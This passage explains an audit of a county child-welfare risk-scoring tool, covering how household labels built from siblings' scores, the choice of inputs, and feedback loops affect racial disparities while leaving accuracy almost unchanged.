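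One choice was how to combine the scores of children in the same family. Staff see only the highest score or a single label for the household, so one child's score can determine the whole family's rating. In the auditors' hypothetical example, a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5 and whose siblings, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18. The household gets the high-risk label because of the 15-year-old's score.

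Each score from 1 to 20 covers about 5 percent of children, so about 15 percent score 18 or higher. If siblings' scores were unrelated, 39 percent of families with three children would have at least one child in that range. Siblings' scores are probably related, which would make the true figure lower, but rating a household by its highest child's score still raises the household's rating.

The effect differed by race. Black and non-Black children had similar distributions of individual scores, except at 1 and 20. But with household labels, the county would have rated 33 percent of Black households as high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Family size did not explain the gap, since Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

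A sensitivity test of one child's inputs would not reveal this effect, because the test never changes the rule for combining scores. The auditors had to compare different rules using the same scores.

The auditors also tested the choice of which records to use by retraining the model without data on juvenile probation, a form of court supervision for young offenders. Accuracy, measured by the AUC (the probability that a child who was later removed from home had a higher score than one who was not), fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. But the share of families with a probation record who were labelled high risk fell by more than 10 percent. In the original data, 27 percent of Black households had such a record, compared with 9 percent of others.

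The auditors also removed inputs that record whether someone had *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. Once one of these inputs applies to a family, it always will. The AUC again fell to 0.737. Among households with five or more children on record, the gap between the shares of Black and non-Black families recommended for investigation narrowed from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

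The choice of inputs therefore affected which families the tool flagged but made almost no difference to its accuracy. As with the Catalan models, the developers had little reason to prefer one version on accuracy alone. The ACLU argues that the decision was a matter of policy and should have been open to public debate. The developers had described one threshold for choosing inputs in the first version as "rather arbitrary".

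The audit also includes a one-at-a-time comparison of people whose values were identical on every input the model used, except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of using behavioural health services. Scores were between 0 and 3 points higher when there was such a record. Such comparisons of real people are usually unreliable, but here the auditors knew every input and its weight, so nothing else could have caused the difference.

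The county did not respond to two requests for comment in early 2023. The retrained models had nearly equal AUCs, but retraining on the same records does not solve a problem with the outcome they predict. The tool predicts whether the county will remove a child from home, and its scores influence which families the county investigates. A high score may therefore contribute to the removal that later makes the prediction look correct.
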